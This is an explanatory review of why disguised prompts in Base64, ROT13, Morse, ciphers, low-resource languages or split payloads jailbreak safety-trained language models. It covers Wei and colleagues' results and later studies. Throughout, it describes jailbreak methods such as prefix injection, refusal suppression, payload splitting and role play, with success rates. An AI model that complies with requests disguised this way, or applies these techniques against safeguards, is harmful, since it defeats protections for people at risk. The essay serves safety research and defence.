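# Why Split and Encoded Prompts Get Past Safety Training: The Mismatched Generalization Explanation

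## Safety training and disguised prompts before mid-2023

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, including those for hateful writing or help with a crime. A jailbreak is a changed version of such a request that gets the model to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks disguise the request by writing it in another notation, such as Base64 or Morse code, or by splitting it into pieces. The model can still understand the disguised request, and it complies where it would have refused the undisguised one.

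This seems odd, because a model that can decode a message should also be able to recognize the request in it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the best-known explanation, which is that a model's abilities extend to such inputs but its safety training does not. They called this failure mismatched generalization. Their explanation depends on how a model learns to refuse requests.

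### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the effort. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) says this text usually includes websites, books, Reddit discussions, text in many languages and program code from GitHub. No one specifies in advance which skills the model should learn at this stage. It tends to pick up whatever helps with prediction, and on the open web that can include ciphers, markup and machine-readable encodings as well as prose.

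A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. A further stage teaches it to follow instructions. OpenAI's version, which turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, appears in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them; this set held about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the models' answers from best to worst. A separate network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

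P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and training shifted it towards answers that scored well.

Following instructions is a different skill from declining harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues thought perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they mostly did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. Safety training addresses this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) details Anthropic's early method, which used much the same training process with an extra kind of data. Crowdworkers tried to coax harmful replies out of a model (red teaming) and at each turn marked the more harmful of two replies,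 which the reward model then learned to score lower. Bai and colleagues remark that a flat refusal is probably enough to score very well on such prompts, so the model mainly has to learn to classify requests as harmful. On this account, refusal depends on recognizing harmful requests, which the model learns to do from the examples the developer supplies. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described a variant that replaced human labels for harmful output with a written list of principles and feedback from an AI.

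The later stages of training take far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the computation for pretraining GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. The imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Over 96% of their prompt data was in English.

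Anthropic's harmlessness data were narrower still. There were roughly 44,000 comparisons, and a conversation typically yielded about four, which suggests about 11,000 conversations. The workers were mostly based in the United States and wrote in English, and about twenty of them accounted for some 80% of the data. Nobody asked them to test the model's programming, and the feedback data contain little code. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the models at the centre of the 2023 debate, are proprietary, so these 2022 papers are only indirect evidence of how their makers trained them to refuse. Still, the difference in scale between the stages is so large that it is hard to dispute that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does.

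### Persuasion and disguise

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as starting from a prompt, P, that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The attacker can use only the ordinary chat interface. The response doesn't have to be accurate or useful, because the definition is meant to capture the failure to refuse.

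By early 2023, jailbreaking was already a public hobby. Fortune (2023) described Jailbreak Chat, a website where Alex Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and visitors voted on them. Many popular prompts relied on role play. The best known, DAN, gave the model dense instructions for playing a character of that name. Role-play prompts typically state the request openly and give the model a reason to comply, such as that the character would agree or that the scene is fictional.

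Disguise needs no such reason. It keeps the meaning of the request but hides the words that would mark it as harmful. Asking for a poem about a sunflower "as a pirate with no rules" is persuasion, while writing the same request in Morse code is disguise. The two are easy to combine, which makes several early results harder to interpret. But disguise works only if the model can undo it, whereas persuasion works on a model that understands ordinary language.

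Developers made some progress against role play first. Wei and colleagues found that a role-play prompt from Albert's site failed with Claude v1.3 on all 32 of their test requests, but succeeded with GPT-4 on three quarters of them. Albert had overstated the progress when he told Vice earlier that GPT-4 no longer allowed the role-play jailbreaks that had worked on its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

### Base64

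Base64 is a standard way of writing any computer data using only common printable characters, for instance to send an image in an email. It uses no secret key, and any programmer can quickly decode it. Its alphabet has 64 characters: capital letters stand for the values 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and two symbols for 62 and 63. Since 64 is two to the sixth power, each character carries six bits (binary digits).

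Computers store ordinary English letters as bytes of eight bits. The word "Cat" is therefore three bytes, 01000011, 01100001 and 01110100, or 24 bits in a row. Base64 cuts the same 24 bits into four groups of six and looks each one up:

| Six bits | Value | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 010000 | 16 | Q |
| 110110 | 54 | 2 |
| 000101 | 5 | F |
| 110100 | 52 | 0 |

Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, so "Cat" becomes "Q2F0". Wei and colleagues mistakenly describe it as turning each byte into three characters, but the error doesn't affect their experiments.

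Base64's six-bit groups straddle the boundaries between letters, so a word's encoding depends on its position in the text. "Cat" becomes "Q2F0", but with a space in front it becomes "IENhdA==" (the equals signs are padding), which shares no characters with "Q2F0". A filter that searches for a forbidden word will not find it in Base64, and the encoded text does not look like the English conversations from which a model learned to refuse. A model that reads Base64 must have learned the correspondence from examples, probably during pretraining.

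### Splitting, smuggling and the security analogy

Payload splitting has a similar effect without any code. A user might ask a model to join "sunf" and "lower" and write a poem about the result. The word "sunflower" doesn't appear in the prompt, but the model has to produce it, at least implicitly, to do the task.

The technique and its name come from computer security, where an attacker may break a malicious program (the payload) into parts too small for a virus scanner to recognise. Kang, Li and colleagues applied it to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (February 2023). They started from the idea that a model that follows instructions well begins to resemble a computer that runs programs. They showed that ChatGPT could store pieces of text under letter names, join them, carry out steps in sequence and choose between two actions depending on a condition. In one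 harmless demonstration, the prompt assigned "Write a Twitter thread" to one letter and "on inflation" to another, and ChatGPT joined the halves and wrote the thread. Kang and colleagues reasoned that if a model can run small programs, the tricks that hide malicious programs from scanners should also hide malicious requests.

They adapted three such tricks. Obfuscation meant misspelling sensitive terms or replacing them with synonyms. They also called splitting "indirection". Virtualization, a security term they used for role play, meant building up a fictional situation over several prompts. They tested each trick on 25 scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. OpenAI's defences let 13 of the 25 through with no disguise, including every scam and product promotion. Of the 12 that the defences stopped, splitting got 11 past them, and each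 of the other two methods got all 12 past.

These numbers show that the defences of early 2023 were weak, but they are much weaker evidence about safety training itself. Kang and colleagues counted a success when a prompt triggered neither OpenAI's input filter nor its output filter and the model also gave a usable answer. The filters are separate programs around the model, so a success may mean that a filter missed a misspelt word, and the headline rates do not separate such cases from failures of the model's own training. The template for the splitting attack also introduced a fictional model without restrictions, so the attack combined persuasion with disguise. And if a typing error was enough to get through, the success of a more elaborate method proves little about that method. After Kang and colleagues disclosed the attacks, OpenAI blocked many of the specific prompts, though modified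 versions still worked.

The paper's more lasting argument is that a filter which inspects prompts without running the model can catch only so much. Kang and colleagues inferred this from the fact that, in general, the only way to learn what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it, which is related to the undecidability of the halting problem. That result is stronger than the case requires, since rejoining two strings or decoding Base64 is a short computation that always finishes. Filtering is difficult in practice because a filter must anticipate which of countless such computations a user will ask for, and the model can perform any that it has the skill for. Kang and colleagues also conjectured that encoding or encrypting a prompt would work as a disguise, and left that to future research.

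Users were finding the same thing by trial and error and calling it "token smuggling". Tokens are the units in which a model takes in text. Nicholas Carlini explains that common words have their own tokens, while longer words break into a few. Cutting "sunflower" in an unusual place gives the model different tokens from the usual ones, and the word gets through undetected. One user whom Vice interviewed described a looser version, in which the user hides the request inside a piece of code, asks for help with the code, and lets the model work out what the code would print. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a prompt-hacking competition, treats payload splitting and token smuggling as one technique. It traces the name "token smuggling" to a Reddit user in 2023 and lists another name, "fragmentation concatenation attack", from 2022, so the idea was probably circulating before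 Kang and colleagues wrote about it.

In the 2023 debate, payload splitting meant a single prompt whose pieces the model itself reassembles, but the term has since widened. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) counts attacks spread over several turns of a conversation as payload splitting, and *Agentic AI Security* (2025) applies the term to fragments scattered through résumés that an automated screening system will summarise together.

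Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted on Twitter that encoding prompts in Morse code was another way to jailbreak the model. His post was an anecdote and gave no count of attempts or failures. The example was still stronger evidence than a misspelling that fools a filter, because Morse code replaces every letter of the request, and GPT-4 had to decode all of it before it could answer.

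### The belief that safety carried over

Such reports mattered because other research had given some reason to expect safety training to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of input. Ouyang and colleagues had found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, and answered questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. They took this to suggest that training could produce the desired behaviour on inputs that no human had supervised. Bai and colleagues found that feedback on ordinary conversation made their larger code models better at writing Python. On safety, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reported that, across three sizes, models trained with human feedback became harder to red team as they grew. In 2023 Wei and colleagues cited both the InstructGPT paper and that of Bai and colleagues for the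 claim that safety training generalises across languages.

The InstructGPT evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. Only instruction-following carried over to other languages, and only "sometimes". Bai and colleagues themselves pointed out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, so it could hardly have shown that refusals carry over. Later work has strengthened the finding about instructions. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024), models with mainly English pretraining followed composite instructions in other languages 65% of the time. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on English instructions could still follow Finnish ones, though fewer than half its replies were in Finnish.

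A disguised prompt is dangerous when the model has learned to follow instructions in the prompt's notation but has not learned to refuse harmful requests in it. If neither behavior extends to the notation, the model does not understand the request, and if both do, it declines. Each demonstration that instruction following generalizes well therefore makes it more important to know whether refusal generalizes too, and the 2022 evidence on other languages did not settle that.

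Bai and colleagues wrote that they had studied average behaviour and had not addressed the worst case, which they expected to become more pressing as systems met conditions unlike their training. They also tested a detector that uses the model's internal activity to measure how far a prompt lies from ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, it ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, and about 94% after seeing ten harmful examples. However, both sets of prompts came from natural-language conversations with crowdworkers. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, which followed up Barak's observation in August 2023, notes that most work on safety alignment had likewise dealt with inputs and outputs in natural language.

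## The 2023 explanation and the experiments behind it

Most writing on jailbreaks in early 2023 listed prompts that worked, but Wei and colleagues wanted to know why those prompts worked. They traced the cause to how developers train models, used this explanation to design new jailbreaks, and tested them against the best models of the time. They presented the paper as a talk at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

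### The argument

Wei and colleagues argue that pretraining is so much larger than safety training that it gives a model many abilities safety training never covers. They suppose that large models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 pick up Base64 during pretraining and then learn to follow instructions written in it, but that safety training contains nothing as unnatural as a request in Base64. Such a request is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse, so the model answers it like any other instruction.

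Some of these steps are better supported than others. Anyone with access to a model can check whether it reads Base64, but the safety data are private, so the claim about what they contain is a guess. Wei and colleagues present it as a guess, calling the supposition "likely" and the conclusion "plausible".

The argument also doesn't explain why instruction following carried over to Base64 when refusal, on this account, did not. The training that taught these models to follow instructions presumably contained little Base64 either. One possible reason is that following an instruction draws on skills the model already has from pretraining, while refusal is a behavior that later training adds for certain kinds of request. Wei and colleagues report the difference as an observation, without proposing a mechanism, and take it as a warning against assuming that safety training generalizes far beyond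 its examples.

The idea is easier to examine when stated as two sets. Let C be the inputs that a model can understand and act on, and let S be the inputs on which its safety training works, so that it refuses if the request is harmful. The vulnerable region V is what remains of C after S is taken away:

V = C \ S

A harmful request in plain English lies in both sets, and one in a cipher that the model cannot read lies outside C.

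Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, made a similar division but based it on training data. Their vulnerable region is the part of the pretraining text that the safety data don't cover. The two divisions can differ because training usually generalizes somewhat beyond its examples, so S may be larger than the safety data, and a sharp border between S and the rest is a simplification. GPT-4's behaviour suggests that its safety training did generalize this way. It refused most of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues sent it in Base64, so if its safety data contained no Base64, refusal had still partly generalized to it.

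Wei and colleagues also apply the idea to much more than disguised requests. They include prompts that place a request among unrelated ones, require an unusual output format such as JSON (a notation for structured data), or ask for text in the style of a particular website. This breadth helped them think of new attacks, but it makes the explanation harder to refute. Nobody outside the companies can measure how far a prompt is from the safety data, so people may call a prompt out-of-distribution just because it worked. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols, shows the difficulty. It looks unlike ordinary conversation and the models could read it, yet it got harmful answers to only 3 of 32 requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude. Perhaps leetspeak is close enough to English for refusal to carry over, or perhaps the safety data included some. The explanation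 is consistent with either possibility, and would also have been consistent with leetspeak working.

### Competing objectives

The other failure that Wei and colleagues describe can occur with familiar input. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. In prefix injection, for instance, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. After that opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, because in ordinary text people seldom agree warmly and then decline. A related method, refusal suppression, forbids the phrases that refusals usually contain.

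The tests of competing objectives were fairly clean. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening used in prefix injection with "Hello!", the number of harmful answers from GPT-4 fell from 7 to 2 out of 32. When they reversed the rules of refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers, the number fell from 8 to 0 on GPT-4 and from 5 to 0 on Claude. Prefix injection never worked on Claude with either opening, so that comparison supports the idea only for GPT-4.

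### How the experiments worked

Wei and colleagues concentrated on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo as a comparison. They tested 30 methods, including the undisguised request and several stripped-down variants that served as controls. To limit the effect of unannounced updates by the companies, they collected each model's data within six days, between late April and early May 2023. They set the models to choose the most likely next token each time, which removes most of the randomness from the replies.

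The main test set held 32 harmful requests. It included all sixteen examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report, and the other sixteen came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The test was demanding because the companies had used such examples to improve their safety training.

Wei and colleagues built a second set of requests to check that the attacks did not work only on those 32. GPT-4 generated 500 candidates, and 317 remained after the team removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. Because labelling was expensive, they ran only the three strongest attacks on this set. None of the three was a simple disguise, so the paper's results for Base64, ROT13 or payload splitting on their own come only from the 32 requests.

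The researchers sorted the replies by hand into three groups. A reply counted as refused if the model declined the harmful part of the request, and as a harmful answer if it was both harmful and on topic. All other replies counted as unclear, including those in which the model had misread the question. The groups roughly indicate where an input lies in relation to the two sets. A refusal suggests that the input lies in S, and a harmful answer suggests that it lies in V. An unclear reply often suggests that the input lies outside C.

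Wei and colleagues thought that the harmful answers often looked informative, but they did not score the quality of the answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored it for 37 methods in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their figures were usually far below those first reported, and unusual encodings in particular often seemed to make answers worse. The 2023 rates are therefore best read as measuring how often the models failed to refuse.

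To check that a model could still function under each method, Wei and colleagues added one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 answered it correctly under every method. Claude got it wrong under ROT13 and when both question and answer had to be in Base64, although it gave on-topic harmful answers to a good number of requests in that format. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a single question gives an anecdote and not a rate, so it cannot settle how well a model reads a notation. Claude also failed the question under two role-play prompts, where Wei and colleagues report that it refused to answer. Some of its refusals therefore depended on the form of the prompt and had little to do with its content.

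### The results for disguised requests

The table gives the share of the 32 requests in each group. ROT13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so "Cat" becomes "Png".

| Form of the request | GPT-4: harmful answer | GPT-4: refused | GPT-4: unclear | Claude: harmful answer | Claude: refused | Claude: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
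| Base64 request and answer | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Base64 request only | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Base64 answer only | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Base64 request, no instructions | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Automated payload splitting | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ROT13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

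Disguising the prompts clearly led to more harmful answers. Without disguise, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude gave none. When the prompts and answers were both in Base64, the counts rose to 11 for GPT-4 and 12 for Claude. With payload splitting, they rose to 11 and 19. The exact rates are much less certain than the increase because there were only 32 prompts. For 11 out of 32, a rate of 0.34, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.52.

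ROT13 fits the two-set picture differently, because both models mostly failed to read it. One reply to a ROT13 question about unlicensed guns recommended websites for fonts. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about whether refusal had carried over to ROT13. Of the 12 GPT-4 replies not classed as unclear, 5 were harmful answers, a proportion no lower than for Base64.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models to invent ways of disguising requests. In the automated version of this test, a model rewrote a request in a form it could still understand, then answered the rewritten version. This succeeded on 7 requests with GPT-4 and 4 with Claude. During testing, Claude sometimes chose Base64 unprompted, and GPT-4 once produced leetspeak in Spanish. If a model can invent notations, a developer cannot list in advance every form of request the model can read.

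### Why the strongest attacks are weak evidence

The paper's most striking figures come from prompts that combine several methods. The best combination got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 30 of the 32 requests, and a slightly simpler one got them from Claude on 27. On the 317 held-out requests, the same two attacks succeeded 93% and 89% of the time, respectively. These results show that the models were easy to jailbreak, but they provide little evidence about mismatched generalization.

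The simplest combination attack used Base64 with prefix injection and refusal suppression, the two standard examples of competing objectives. It succeeded on 18 requests with GPT-4 and 21 with Claude, well above Base64 alone. The more elaborate versions added rules about style and asked for website content. Wei and colleagues did not test the same combination in plain English, so there is no way to tell how much of its success came from mismatched generalization and how much from competing objectives.

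Their claim of success on all 32 requests is even less specific. It is based on a hypothetical attacker who tries 28 methods, including role play, and needs only one to work.

Better evidence for the explanation is that Wei and colleagues used their two principles to design new jailbreaks, and many of them worked. But an attack designed around one mechanism may succeed through another, and finding out which mechanism is responsible requires testing the attack's parts separately.

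### Taking the Base64 attack apart

Wei and colleagues ran ablations on the Base64 attack, meaning they removed one part at a time to see how much it mattered. The full attack encodes the request in Base64 and also asks for the answer in Base64. In one variant they encoded the request but let the model answer normally, and in another they left the request in English but asked for an encoded answer.

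From the results they concluded that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, and that doing both is by far the most potent. The second claim is well supported. Encoding only the request produced 3 harmful answers from GPT-4 and none from Claude, and encoding only the answer produced 2 and 1. The separate effects add up to 5 and 1, compared with 11 and 12 for the full attack.

The first half of the claim is not well supported. On GPT-4, encoding the input succeeded on one more request than encoding the output, and on Claude the reverse was true. When Wei and colleagues reran all the Base64 attacks on the GPT models after finding a typing error in one prompt, the number of harmful answers changed by at most one. A difference of one request is therefore no larger than the chance variation between two runs of the same test.

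A further variant slightly supports the claim. Sending the encoded request with no instructions produced 5 harmful answers from GPT-4, compared with 2 when only the output was encoded. Claude gave 1 harmful answer in each case.

This matters because the request is the part that safety training supposedly never covered. If that were enough to prevent refusal, encoding the request alone should have worked, at least on a model that could read it. GPT-4 could read Base64 well and still refused 28 of 32 requests encoded this way. In one refusal that the paper reproduces, GPT-4 decoded the request, wrote it out in English and then declined to help. Writing it in English seems to have put the request back into a form to which the model's refusal training applied. When the answer also has to be in Base64, the model has less opportunity to write the request out in English first.

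Wei and colleagues also conclude from the effect of encoded output that the part of an answer already written influences whether the model goes on to refuse, and they note that prefix injection exploits the same property. On this reading, part of the Base64 attack's success comes from competing objectives, because an instruction about the form of the answer makes the usual refusal less likely. The paper's classification is unsettled, since it lists demands about the style of an answer under competing objectives but demands for an unusual output format under mismatched generalization.

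Mismatched generalization alone could also explain the results if the mismatch lies in the output as well as the input, perhaps because safety training never taught the models to write a refusal in Base64. The ablations do not distinguish this from competing objectives, but they do count against the simplest account, in which unfamiliar input alone defeats refusal. A combined account fits the numbers better, with the encoded request making harm harder to recognize and the encoded answer making refusal harder to start, but Wei and colleagues did not test it directly.

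### Payload splitting rests on analogy

Payload splitting was the most effective single method against Claude, with 19 harmful answers, but mismatched generalization has been tested least as an explanation for this method. Wei and colleagues automated it by having GPT-4 pick out the words in each request that a content filter should flag, then cutting those words into fragments for the target model to rejoin. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) points out that payload splitting leaves the answer open to filtering. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 hides the answer too.

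Wei and colleagues classify splitting as mismatched generalization, alongside ciphers and leetspeak, because the model can follow the disguised instruction but its safety training doesn't carry over. That grouping is reasonable, but splitting breaks up only a few words and leaves most of the sentence intact, whereas a Base64 request contains no readable English. It is therefore less clear that a split prompt lies far from the safety data. The model might fail to refuse simply because refusal depends heavily on a few telltale words.

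Besides splitting words, the prompt included a worked example on a harmless subject, the moons of Jupiter, and dictated how the answer had to begin. Prefix injection relies mainly on that kind of instruction, although the wording here was neutral. Wei and colleagues did not test the example and fixed opening with the sensitive words left whole, or the split words without the other features, so the 11 and 19 harmful answers show only that the prompt as a whole worked. The claim that it worked through mismatched generalization rests on its similarity to Base64.

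### What the authors could not see

Wei and colleagues could see neither the training data nor the workings of GPT-4 and Claude, and they acknowledge that this limited them to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. The limitation affects mismatched generalization more than competing objectives. Someone who can only send prompts can still test the effect of reversing an instruction, but they can't establish whether an input is out-of-distribution without knowing the training distribution, which only the companies had access to.

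A direct test would need a model whose safety data researchers could inspect and change. They could check whether the data contained any Base64, add encoded requests with refusals, retrain the model, and see whether the weakness disappeared, both for Base64 and for notations they had not added. The paper's broader recommendation, safety-capability parity, draws on the same untested step. It holds that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Wei and colleagues called for open replications of safety-trained models so that others could study the question, and suggested looking inside the models to see what safety training had changed.

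## Replications and rival explanations, 2023 to 2026

Later in 2023, two teams tried other notations and other languages on a newer version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and both found that it often failed to refuse. Researchers began only in 2025 to test the cause on models whose training they could control or whose parameters they could change.

### Ciphers and low-resource languages

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* tested 199 harmful requests from each of 11 areas of a Chinese safety benchmark, in both Chinese and English. The prompt explained a cipher to the model and gave three worked examples with harmful answers, all in the cipher. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and its verdicts on replies to the crime requests matched human verdicts 96.3% of the time on average.

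GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to undisguised English crime requests, but it answered more than half of them when they were written in ciphers it could read. The worked examples matter a great deal because three harmful answers show the model what kind of reply to give, so the researchers repeated the test with harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from GPT-4.

| Form of the request | With harmful examples | With harmless examples |
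|---|---|---|
| Plain English, described as a cipher | 70.9 | 1.0 |
| ASCII codes (the numbers that stand for letters in a computer) | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| Caesar cipher (each letter moves three places) | 73.4 | 25.6 |
| Morse code | 55.3 | 39.7 |

The first row is SelfCipher, which uses no cipher and only tells the model that the conversation is in one. With harmful examples, it worked about as well as the real ciphers, so the high rates in that column are weak evidence about the effect of encoding. The column with innocent examples is better evidence for mismatched generalization, because Caesar and Morse still got many more harmful answers than plain English did under similar framing.

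The ASCII results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4 gave sensible, relevant replies in all 50 of the ASCII exchanges that people checked, but it almost never answered harmfully when the examples in the prompt were harmless. Claude 2 replied sensibly in ASCII 96% of the time and gave no harmful answers, even when the examples were harmful. A model can evidently read an unusual notation and still respond safely in it. The models failed to learn ciphers with a random alphabet, which could not have occurred in pretraining, even from more than ten examples. This supports the view that the ability to read ciphers comes from pretraining.

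Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, jailbroke the model by translation alone, without framing or examples. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 answered under 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried each of the four low-resource languages tested (those with little available text) would have succeeded on 79% of the requests. Trying all four languages would have worked on 22% of requests for the group with a moderate amount of text, and 11% for the group with plenty, which included Italian and Arabic. The rates for Hmong and Guarani were lower, at 29% and 16%, but about two thirds of the replies in those languages were unclear, much as with ROT13 earlier.

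Translated prompts are in one way a cleaner case than Base64 because they didn't specify the form of the answer, so competing objectives can hardly explain the result. GPT-4 also refused least often in the languages where safety data are presumably scarcest. Yong and colleagues interpret the failure as mismatched generalization, but they acknowledge that they show how the attack works and not why. They had no access to GPT-4's training data, and machine translation may have garbled some requests.

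Yong and colleagues also retested Base64, which now got a harmful answer to one of the 520 requests, compared with 11 of 32 for Wei and colleagues a few months before. They suggest OpenAI may have added protection against it. If so, the protection was narrow, because the same version of GPT-4 still answered harmful requests in Morse and Caesar. The two studies used different requests and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but mismatched generalization would predict that a fix for one notation would not work for similar ones.

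### Knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

Wei and colleagues could not see what safety data a model had learned from. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They trained the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The trained model refused plainly worded harmful requests almost every time but failed badly against jailbreaks. They wanted to find out whether the model lacked the safety knowledge needed to handle the jailbreaks or had it and didn't use it.

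To find out, they randomly sampled many answers to each prompt and scored the model on the safest one. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded. The first column uses only the model's single most likely answer.

| Kind of prompt | Most likely answer | Safest of 8 | Safest of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompts from Jailbreak Chat | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
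| SelfCipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Request put in the past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model knows enough to handle these attacks, but that refusal training doesn't consistently bring out that knowledge. The figures only partly support this. Attack success rates must fall as the number of answers grows, because one safe answer among 64 is enough for the attack to count as a failure, and a garbled reply may count as safe. The rates also fall more slowly than they would by chance alone. If each answer to a SelfCipher prompt had an independent 58% chance of being harmful, all eight would be harmful only about 1% of the time (0.58 to the eighth power), but the observed figure is 34%. So the model probably answered many requests harmfully nearly every time and was less consistent on others.

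Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained the same base model on harmful requests from the same collection, but this time the training answers included reasoning about the request before the refusal. When only its most likely answer was counted, this model complied with none of the SelfCipher prompts, 4% of those from Jailbreak Chat, 17% of those in the past tense and 44% of the persuasive ones. The protection reached much further than before even though the safety data covered the same kinds of request, so how far safety training generalizes depends on how the model learns to respond to the requests in its training data as well as on which requests it sees.

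Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a standard inequality from the theory of learning:

error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + d + λ

Here d is the distance between the two kinds of prompt in the model's internal representation, and λ is an error that no training of that model can remove. More data reduces the first term. They argue that a flat refusal is so easy to learn that the model picks up superficial cues, and d stays large. They did not calculate d, but they plotted the model's internal activity. The jailbreaks were mixed in with the ordinary requests in the refusal-trained model and mostly separate from them in the model trained to reason.

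This refines mismatched generalization more than it competes with it, since it proposes a reason for the mismatch. But it does not yet explain encoded prompts, because the only "cipher" in the experiment was SelfCipher, which is plain language. The experiment did not test whether reasoning would help as much with Base64 or Morse.

### Shared representations and the source of harmful answers

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, where they studied why a jailbreak that works on one model often works on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they found which other prompts each model placed nearest to each of 10,000 harmless prompts, then checked how much the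 two models agreed. When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers, using only harmless instructions. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator now worked better against the model it had imitated. They took this as a sign that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, rather than succeeding merely because safety training fails to generalize.

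The two ideas are compatible, however. If two models represent text alike, safety training may well miss the same inputs in both. The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers do, and it attributes cipher attacks to the quirks of individual models. The argument from shared flaws therefore applies mainly to attacks that persuade the model, and much less to those that disguise the request.

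Ciphers may transfer poorly between models for the simpler reason that many open models can't read them. In the 2023 cipher study, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 gave sensible replies to at most 6% of requests in ASCII. A jailbreak won't transfer to a model that can't read its notation, whatever that model's safety training.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked at a later step, the writing of the harmful answer itself. They gave each parameter W in a model a score:

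I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer given the request)

A negative score means that setting the parameter to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. They then removed the parameters that contributed most to harmful answers, but kept any that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters was enough, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

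After this pruning, the models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks and kept most of their other abilities, though they refused somewhat more harmless requests. The main jailbreaks tested either began the model's answer for it or disabled its ability to refuse, and results were similar for five others. Pruning based on requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain its dangers. When they were unable to refuse, they often produced incoherent text.

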